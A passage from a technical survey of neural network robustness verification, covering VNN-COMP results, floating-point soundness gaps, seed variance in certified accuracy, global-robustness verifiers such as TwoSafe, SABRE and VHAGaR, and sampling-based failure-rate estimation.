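VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, gives the best comparison of what they can do. Under the 2025 rules (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each task, and the limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives every benchmark the same weight.

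A correct answer scores 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores nothing, so guessing "robust" after a failed proof raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. SobolBox infers the output range from samples and optimisation instead of proving it. On a 2026 benchmark of image-generating networks, it answered 19 tasks correctly and two incorrectly, for a total of −110 points.

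The table compares the main tools in 2025 and in July 2026, using the stricter of two scoring rules for 2025.

| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2025 wrong answers | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | 2026 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
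| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck unexpectedly came second and gave no wrong answers. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Branching and the other refinements therefore seem to matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples. The comparison probably exaggerates their value, since the designers of several benchmarks removed images that simple bounds could verify.

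The number of parameters says little about how hard a network is to verify, as the winner's results in 2026 show.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
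| Residual network, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks because some of its 18 tasks allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves nearly the whole network stable. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify, partly because they contain softmax and other operations that are more difficult to bound than a ReLU. Some properties in ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark, originally took days to check, but three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each.

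The competition's organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to it. The designers of the transformer benchmark had already removed images that a strong attack could break. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining images and received full marks because no tool found a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so proofs that no other tool reproduced deserve some doubt.

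One benchmark addresses this problem with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, which PGD has difficulty finding. The winner's only wrong answer in 2026 was on this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program could check them.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

Robust accuracy lies between the lower bound given by proofs and the upper bound given by attacks, and a complete verifier can make the two bounds equal. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019) for an MNIST network at an L-infinity delta of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that the network was robust on the rest.

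Incomplete verifiers leave a wider gap between the share of inputs proved robust and the share that could be. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example in which at most 48% of a set of MNIST digits could be robust. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, which usually gives tighter bounds than linear methods but needs much more computation, certified 22% of the digits in 156 minutes. Running a faster linear verifier first, and the semidefinite one only on the digits that remained, certified 36% in 72 minutes, which narrowed the gap from 26 percentage points to 12. In theory the semidefinite verifier should have certified every digit that the linear one could, but its calculations often failed to converge. One sound proof is enough to certify an image, so combining verifiers can raise the certified share but never lower it.

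More recent figures come from six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe. The networks' designer trained them to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each network's robust accuracy can be at most the share of images that were either certified or left undecided.

| Dataset and delta | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible |
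|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

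At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided images. If most of these are robust, the wide network is the more robust of the two. More computing time might settle the question, though the 2,994 undecided images in all six rows had already taken about 35 days of running time.

At 8/255 the gap is little more than a point, so these networks' robust accuracy is almost exactly known. It is about half that of the best network on RobustBench, which keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same delta. The RobustBench figure is only an upper bound, so part of the difference may come from adversarial examples that nobody has found. Much of it is probably because training a network to be easy to verify lowers its accuracy, since the 8/255 networks in the table mislabel more than 40%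 of even the unaltered images. Developers currently have to choose between a network with high accuracy under attack and one with a lower but proven figure. Randomised smoothing is a third option, with guarantees that hold at a stated level of statistical confidence.

### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Verifiers normally treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. On a computer, the network rounds after each operation, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a property correctly proved for exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a computer.

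One of their examples is the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, the result is 1. In single precision, which uses 32 bits, the computer can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

An attacker who supplies the network can exploit this. Suppose the two-input network's output included the extra term

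$$10 \times \big(1 - (2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24})\big)$$

The term is zero in exact arithmetic, so the proof of robustness up to 0.15 still holds, but in single precision the term is 10 and the network gives label B to every input near the reference point. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden detectors of this kind, which respond to the precision or the order of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the proof would not cover the network as it runs in floating point.

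These attacks require a malicious developer who knows how the network will run. In ordinary networks, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly when a proof holds by a tiny margin. Such cases occurred in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. When they checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, because many "robust" answers now conflicted with a counterexample that counted as valid. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495. For 2026, the organisers decided that a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but can't be used to penalise another tool's proof.

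Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should account for the hardware and software that run the network, though they expect this to be much harder computationally. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising alternative. Until such verifiers exist, it makes sense to test the deployed network with attacks even after a verifier has proved the ideal version robust.

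### Variation between training runs

A proof of local robustness applies to one set of weights, so it doesn't carry over to a retrained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measures how much the share of images with provable robustness changes when only the random seed differs, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The researchers trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, stopping each at about 99.4% accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test digits for each network, with a limit of five minutes per digit.

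| L-infinity delta | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary tests can therefore have very different certified results. Certified results varied less in a second set of ten networks, which detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, with standard deviations of 4.9 to 11.8 points.

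The choice of delta makes the differences between the MNIST networks look especially large. Near 0.007, the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in delta, so a difference of roughly 0.001, or about 14%, between the networks' typical provable radii would be enough to produce the 28.9-point spread. That is still a substantial difference between networks with the same design and training data. Some of it may reflect how easy each network is to verify rather than how robust it is, because the certified share omits images on which the verifier ran out of time.

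The study also surveys 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. Their largest gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none gives a confidence interval. The researchers conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing. This may be too harsh, since they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and results could vary less between seeds when training aims at provable robustness. But nobody can tell from a single training run whether a gain of two or three points comes from a better method or from chance variation between seeds.

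The researchers object that training several networks and keeping the one with the most proofs amounts to tuning on the test set. To check whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others, they split the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, the certified shares in the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 at every delta. For the Mars networks the correlation was as low as 0.311, although with only 50 images in each half, chance could hide a real difference between seeds. Selecting a seed doesn't invalidate any individual proof, but the certified share should then be measured on images not used in the selection.

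## Checking global robustness with pairs of inputs

A global robustness property compares two runs of a network, so a single run cannot violate it. For example, the two-input network used above to illustrate local proofs outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.2 at (0.6, 0.6). These inputs are 0.1 apart in L-infinity, so the pair violates a requirement that the output change by less than 0.15 within that distance. A verifier therefore has to analyze two runs at once, with neither input known in advance.

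### Two copies of one network

Katz and colleagues give the solver two copies of the network, N₁ and N₂, with the same weights. Linear constraints keep the two inputs within delta of each other, and the solver looks for a pair in the region D that satisfies the negated property:

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \bigvee_{\ell \in L} |C(N_1, x_1, \ell) - C(N_2, x_2, \ell)| \ge \varepsilon$$

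If no such pair exists, the network is (δ, ε)-globally-robust in D.

They name two reasons why this takes much longer than a local proof. The main one is that Reluplex can fix fewer ReLUs in advance over a large region than over a small ball. The other is that the second copy of the network doubles the number of variables and ReLUs.

In the two-input network, both ReLUs are always active in the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.2), so a local query has a single case. A global query over the unit square has four cases, because the second ReLU can be active or inactive in each copy of the network. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the worst case rises from 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs for a local query to 2⁶⁰⁰ for a global one. In 2017, Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

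### Bounding differences instead of outputs

Quick bounds of the kind used in local proofs work badly if a verifier applies them to each copy separately. The output of the two-input network is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Over the unit square, the first term is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 3. These bounds alone show only that the two copies' outputs differ by at most 3. Even the exact output range, 0 to 2, would show only that they differ by at most 2. Neither calculation uses the fact that the inputs are close together.

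Following the difference between the two inputs through the network works better. At a delta of 0.1, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each change by at most 0.2. A ReLU never changes its output by more than its input changes, so each term changes by at most 0.2 and the output by at most 0.4. The true maximum change is 0.2, because the output equals x₁ plus the larger of x₁ and x₂, and each of these can change by at most 0.1.

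Wang, Huang and Zhu build this idea into the two-copy encoding. In the version of Katz and colleagues, only the inputs and outputs of the two copies are connected. The interleaved version also has variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron. Let d be the change in a ReLU's input and r the change in its output. Then r always lies between 0 and d. If d can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, it follows that

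$$\frac{l\,(u - d)}{u - l} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{u\,(d - l)}{u - l}$$

These limits are linear, so a verifier can use them without splitting into cases. In the two-input network, let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in x₁ and x₂. The first ReLU is active throughout the square and contributes exactly d₁ + d₂. The second contributes at most (d₁ − d₂)/2 + 0.1. The total is at most 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.1, which is never more than 0.3. This bound is closer to the true value than 0.4.

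The benefit was larger in Wang, Huang and Zhu's example, a network with three ReLUs whose output can change by at most 0.2 in either direction. Linear bounds on each copy separately gave a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for this change, and using difference variables narrowed it to −0.275 to 0.275.

Their program combines these bounds with two other techniques. It analyses two or three layers at a time and passes the ranges it finds to the next group. It also treats some ReLUs exactly, choosing those where the linear bounds are loosest. The researchers set delta to 0.001 and compared the program with two exact methods on small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption.

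| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact mixed-integer program | Interleaved bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 12 | 130 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 seconds | 1 second |
| 32 | Over 24 hours | 74 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 64 | Over 24 hours | Over 24 hours | 50 seconds |

Where the exact epsilon was known, the interleaved method's value was 13% to 40% higher. The largest network it analyzed, an MNIST classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons, took 3.5 hours. No exact method could handle a network of that size, so the only check on the result is a lower bound from attacks. For two of the ten outputs, the proven epsilons are nearly three times the largest changes an attack could produce.

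### VHAGaR and the lowest safe confidence

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, instead uses two copies of the network to look for the lowest lead in raw scores at which a label is safe from every permitted change. Standard optimisation programs cannot accept a condition that must hold for all inputs, so VHAGaR searches for the largest lead at which a permitted change can still alter some input's label. The two answers differ only by the smallest step in the computer's arithmetic.

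VHAGaR uses a mixed-integer solver to find lower and upper limits on the answer. The solver raises the lower limit when it finds an input whose label can be changed, and reduces the upper limit as it improves its bound. A user can stop the solver at any time and still have a range that contains the answer.

Much of the speed comes from identifying where the two copies must agree. Suppose the permitted change blackens one pixel. Every first-layer neuron that does not receive this pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on/off variable can serve for both. The value of a first-layer neuron with a positive weight on the pixel cannot increase. On an MNIST network with 550 neurons and a black square of three by three pixels, the solver found the exact answer in about a minute with these relations, but without them it still had a wide range of possible answers after three hours.

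The verifier has less information to use with L-infinity changes, because every pixel's value can rise or fall. The table shows the L-infinity results for networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran the verifier for up to three hours on each pair of original and target labels and averaged the results. Leads are percentages of the largest lead the network can give any input.

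| Network | Neurons | Delta | Lowest safe lead | Minutes | Largest lead on a dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57% to 58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.1 | 80% to 81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23% to 44% | 180 | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49% to 59% | 166 | 30% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
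| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30% to 59% | 178 | 46% |

The largest network was among the quickest to verify, so the number of neurons again predicts difficulty poorly. The last column matters more to a user. At a delta of 0.1, the lowest safe lead on both MNIST networks, on average over the pairs of labels, is higher than the lead on any dataset image, so the guarantee is correct but covers hardly any real digits. At 0.05, the network with 2,077 neurons gives a useful guarantee, since some digits have leads well above 25%.

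Across all the kinds of change tested, the average remaining range was 1.9 percentage points for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Many of Marabou's upper limits were above 100%, higher than any input can reach, so they guaranteed nothing.

### Splitting on differences

When linear bounds on the differences are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, as in branch and bound for local robustness. A local verifier splits on whether a ReLU is active or inactive. SABRE, the tool introduced in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, instead splits on whether the ReLU's input is higher in the first copy or in the second.

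In the two-input network, one such split is enough. If x₁ − x₂ rises or stays the same, the second ReLU adds at most d₁ − d₂ to the change, so the total is at most 2d₁, which is at most 0.2. If x₁ − x₂ falls, the second ReLU adds nothing, so the total is at most d₁ + d₂, which is also at most 0.2.

| Method | Limit on the output change at delta 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals for the two runs | 3 |
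| Intervals for each neuron's difference | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds on each neuron's difference | 0.3 |
| Linear bounds with one split on a difference | 0.2 |
| True maximum | 0.2 |

This split does not make the ReLU linear, as a split into active and inactive would. If the ReLU's input rises by 0.1, its output may rise by anything from 0 to 0.1. SABRE can therefore run out of splits without reaching an answer, so it is incomplete even with unlimited time.

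SABRE first runs an older program, RaVeN, which bounds differences without splitting. The researchers tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits of seven minutes for ACAS Xu, ten minutes for MNIST, and 30 minutes to two hours for the rest.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Solved by splitting | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
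| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |

Splitting nearly tripled the number of solved problems, from 115 to 319, but 498 remained open. On ACAS Xu, splitting on differences solved 67 extra problems, while two methods that split on individual ReLUs solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10, splitting on differences solved 23 extra problems, while the other two methods solved 28 and 31. The individual splits did better there when the two inputs had to be within 1/256 of each other, but the difference splits did better at 3/256. The paper's explanation is that the CIFAR-10 network has many unstable ReLUs, so each split on a small difference improves the bound only slightly.

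For images, these problems are "global" only in a limited sense. The region D is a box around one chosen image, in which each pixel can change by at most 2/256 to 12/256, depending on the problem. A proof covers every pair of inputs in this box, but not inputs outside it. The box is much smaller than the set of all possible images, which probably explains how SABRE can handle networks with thousands of neurons.

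### Pairs that straddle a cut

Verifiers can also divide the input region, but checking each part separately misses any pair with one input on each side of a split. For example, if a verifier splits the one-input classifier's range at its decision boundary, 0.5, all inputs within each half share a label, apart from the tie at 0.5. Both halves therefore pass even the requirement that nearby inputs always share a label, because the verifier never compares inputs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which have different labels.

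*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* avoids this by splitting the set of pairs instead of the set of inputs. Suppose one input ranges from 0 to 1 and delta is 0.1. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, describes each pair by a shared point between 0.05 and 0.95, from which each copy's input can move up or down by at most 0.05. This produces exactly the pairs in the range that are at most 0.1 apart, as the researchers confirmed with the proof assistant Isabelle. TwoSafe then cuts the shared point's range at 0.5, so that one half covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. Because the halves overlap, every permitted pair belongs to at least one of them.

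The obvious alternatives all have flaws. If both copies use the same point, the verifier checks only pairs of identical inputs and misses every real counterexample. If the two inputs are independent, the method is sound, but it lets them differ by up to 1 instead of 0.1. If one input is the other plus a change of up to 0.1, it may fall outside the valid range and produce counterexamples at inputs such as −0.1 that the network will never receive.

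TwoSafe carries these sets through the network as zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and a list of independent adjustments, each of limited size. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another exactly, but each unstable ReLU is approximated by a linear function, which adds an adjustment to cover the error. TwoSafe tracks one zonotope for each run and a third for the difference between the runs. At the output, it solves a linear program for each pair of labels to check whether both could occur with enough confidence. It replaces the softmax condition with a lead in raw scores. For example, a confidence above 0.9 requires a lead of more than ln 9, or about 2.2.

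The researchers ran TwoSafe for up to two hours per problem on both confidence-based definitions. The asymmetric definition forbids any label change from an input that the network classifies confidently, and the symmetric one forbids a change only if the network is confident in both labels. The LHC network classifies particles at CERN, and the HAR network recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings.

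| Network | Delta | Threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timed out | Timed out |
| | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | Proved, 58 seconds |
| | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 seconds | Proved, 38 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timed out | Proved, 6,914 seconds |
| | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 seconds | Proved, 6,355 seconds |
| | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 seconds | Proved, 146 seconds |
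| HAR, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 seconds | Proved, 11 seconds |
| | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 seconds |
| | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timed out | Timed out |
| | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | Proved, 11 seconds |
| | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 seconds | Proved, 7.2 seconds |

The 2024 program by Athavale and colleagues, which runs two copies of the network through Marabou, had been tested on networks with at most 15 ReLUs. It could not verify any of the problems in the table. TwoSafe refuted the symmetric property on HAR, so the asymmetric property also fails at that threshold, because its definition is stricter.

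The HAR results are impressive for a network with so many inputs, but the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make networks easier to verify. The deltas are also small, since HAR's inputs are scaled from −1 to 1 and a delta of 0.01 is therefore 0.5% of the range.

The ACAS Xu proofs, which took nearly two hours, may hold trivially, without applying to any input. For every other network, the researchers found an input that the network classifies with enough confidence, but they found none for ACAS Xu.

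These tools are hard to rank because global robustness has no standard benchmarks, and each paper uses its own definition, region and delta. The interleaved method covers every possible image on a network with 5,824 hidden neurons, but its epsilon is loose. SABRE checks only small boxes of images, though on larger networks. Nobody appears to have proved a tight global property over all images for a network as large as those that local verifiers routinely handle.

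### Networks trained for a cheap certificate

Training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant makes the search over pairs unnecessary, because a global Lipschitz bound limits how much the outputs can differ for every pair of inputs. The abstention rule of Leino and colleagues turns this limit into a global guarantee about labels.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the constant for the whole network. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an L2 change. A ReLU never stretches a change, so its factor is 1. In the two-input network, each of the two layers has a factor of √2, so the bound is 2. The bound is exact here, because moving x₁ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2 wherever x₁ is larger than x₂.

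In deep networks, the product of the layers' bounds is often far too high, because the change that one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most. Leino and colleagues report that their training method, which penalises abstentions, gives far tighter bounds than ordinary training.

The global Lipschitz bound only has to be calculated once, after training. Certifying a new input then takes little computation beyond running the network, because the user only compares the top score's lead with a number known in advance. A local Lipschitz bound may be tighter, but the user has to compute it again for each input, and it takes more memory. Leino and colleagues could train a large network for Tiny-ImageNet in hours.

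They also describe a tighter version that bounds how fast the difference between two logits can change, instead of bounding each logit separately. Adding 50x to both logits of the one-input classifier makes their constants 48 and 52, so at x = 0.7, where the lead is 0.8, the certified radius is only 0.8/(48 + 52) = 0.008. The difference still has a constant of 4, which gives the true radius of 0.8/4 = 0.2.

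This approach reduces ordinary accuracy, as the *LipNeXt* comparison shows. It is therefore practical for a developer who can choose how to train the network and accept the errors, but it offers little help in checking an existing network with a large Lipschitz constant.

### Refuting a global property

A search for a pair of inputs that violates a global property can refute it without these methods. An ordinary attack looks for a harmful change to a fixed input, but a pair search can also move the starting input, so it has more ways to succeed.

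VHAGaR uses such a search to speed up its solver. It collects up to 10,000 inputs that the network gives the label in question, drawn from a dataset and from an equal number of random images, and chooses them so that their leads vary widely. It then uses a version of PGD to adjust each input x and its altered copy x′ together. In simplified form, the search maximises

$$C(x, c) - \lambda\, C(x', c)$$

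where C is the lead of label c over its strongest rival and λ is a weight. The first term makes the network more confident about x, and the second pushes x′ towards another label. The weight adapts during the search, because the two aims conflict when x and x′ have to stay close together. If the search succeeds, the lead at x is a level of confidence at which the network is demonstrably not safe.

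Anyone can check a reported pair by measuring the distance between the inputs and running the network on both. This is worth doing even when the pair comes from a verifier. On the LHC and ACAS Xu networks, the program by Athavale and colleagues reported several counterexamples within seconds, but those for properties that TwoSafe had proved were all false. The program approximates softmax, and with five labels the error can reach 0.40, which is enough to make the network appear confident on an input where it is uncertain.

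Wang, Huang and Zhu searched more narrowly, running PGD from each image in the dataset and recording the largest change in the output. On the MNIST network with 5,824 hidden neurons, one output changed by 0.519 at a delta of 2/255, and the proven upper limit for it was 1.521. These results disprove the claim that this output never changes by more than 0.5 and prove that it never changes by more than 1.6, but they leave a limit of 1.0 undecided.

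The pairs behind this refutation start from real digits, so they are relevant to someone who uses the network to read handwriting. A search that can change the starting input may end at an unrecognizable image. For the MNIST network with 2,077 neurons, VHAGaR found labels that could be changed at leads of up to 25% of the maximum, with a delta of 0.05. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen considered only the 70,000 images in a dataset, the figure was 12%. A weaker search may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from inputs unlike any digit.

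Someone who finds such a pair of inputs can look at the two images, measure how far they are from the nearest real image, and repeat the search closer to the data. If the new search finds no such pair, the first pair still refutes global robustness over the original region, but it is a weak reason to reject the network.

This difficulty is smaller for networks with a few physical inputs. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and most combinations within its operating limits could occur in flight. An engineer can directly examine the situation that a counterexample describes. Most combinations of 561 sensor readings or 784 pixels will never occur, and a verifier cannot identify the ones that could.

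## Estimating robustness by sampling

Proving global robustness is infeasible for most image classifiers, so many testers use sampling to estimate a probability instead. This can be either the noise failure rate, which is how often a random change within delta alters the label, or the vulnerable share, which is how often a random input has any adversarial example within delta. If one billionth of the delta-ball around every image has a different label from the image itself, the noise failure rate is one in a billion, but the vulnerable share is 100%.

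Real networks show a similar gap. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that labelled 82% of unaltered images correctly. Uniform random noise reduced this accuracy to 80%, and a PGD attack reduced it to 13%. At least 69 of every 100 images therefore had an adversarial example nearby, although random noise rarely produced one. Estimating the noise failure rate takes only one run of the network per sample, whereas estimating the vulnerable share, like estimating robust accuracy, requires an attack or a proof at every sampled input.

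### What a thousand clean samples establish

If a test fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 samples produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. But a network with a failure rate of 0.2% would still pass all 1,000 tests about one time in seven. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million samples without a failure, and no number of samples lowers it to zero, so a run with no failures doesn't rule out that one exists.

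The scope of the limit depends on what the tester sampled. Testing a thousand noisy copies of one photograph gives an upper limit on how often noise causes failures around that photograph. If the tester instead samples a thousand photographs and proves local robustness for each, the limit applies to the share of vulnerable photographs from the same source. In both cases the samples must be independent and come from the distribution that matters in use, so the limit does not cover inputs picked by an adversary, who does not draw from that distribution.

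### Failures too rare for plain sampling

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate failure rates far below anything that plain sampling can detect. For an image with label c, they define a score that is negative as long as c has the highest logit:

$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c} z_i(x) - z_c(x), \qquad \text{failure rate} = \Pr_{x \sim p}[\,s(x) \ge 0\,]$$

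The tester chooses the distribution p, usually uniform over an L-infinity ball for image tests. The method, adaptive multi-level splitting, replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones.

1. Draw 10,000 points from p and calculate their scores.
2. Keep the tenth of the points with the highest scores, and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 points again. Move each one by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the threshold.
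4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If eight rounds each keep a tenth of the points and 30% of the points in the last round are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. When no failure exists, the threshold never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports zero once its estimate drops below a preset floor. In one MNIST experiment, the floor was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

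Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network, and 172 of them had counterexamples. Plain sampling with ten billion points per property missed the counterexamples to eight of the 172. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling whenever failures were common enough to compare the two.

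The estimates can reveal changes in robustness that a yes-or-no check would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust to perturbations of up to 0.1. Its resistance to random perturbations of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

An estimate of zero does not prove that no failure exists, because the random steps may never have reached the region that contains one. Webb and colleagues also accept that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Their measure is better suited to threats such as sensor noise, where nobody chooses the change.

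### Pairs drawn from real inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that global robustness is too strict for settings without an adversary, and they propose a probabilistic version. Let D be the distribution of real inputs, f the network's list of outputs and η the tolerated failure probability (which they call epsilon). A network is probabilistically robust if

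$$\Pr_{x, x' \sim D}\big[\, \|f(x') - f(x)\| \le k\,\|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le \delta \,\big] \ge 1 - \eta$$

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant k that may fail for a small share of nearby pairs. To check it, the paper's algorithm first works backwards through two copies of the network to find a region that contains every pair that could violate the condition. It then samples only from that region and weights each sample by how likely it is under D. The paper reports no experiments with the algorithm.

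The definition requires a known D. When D is unknown, Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution, but the result then describes inputs from that distribution, which may differ from real ones. For images, the condition covers little except near-duplicates, because two independently taken photographs are almost never within a typical delta of each other. The definition seems better suited to networks that take a few sensor readings as input, where close pairs are common.

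### Inputs from a generative model

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, replace the unknown distribution with a generative model, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. For each class c they train a generator G_c and require

$$\Pr_{z}\big[\, N(G_c(z')) = c \ \text{ for every } z' \text{ with } \|z' - z\| \le r \,\big] \ge 1 - \eta$$

where N is the classifier. The change of up to r applies to the random numbers and not to the pixels, so it may make a digit thicker or more slanted instead of adding noise to it.

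The definition depends on three assumptions about the generator: it produces a wide variety of images, nearly all of them are realistic, and a small change in z makes a small change in the image. Fijalkow and Gupta checked the second assumption by showing 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. They also trained two generators on separate halves of a large digit collection and got similar results from both, which suggests that the choice of generator matters little if it is well trained.

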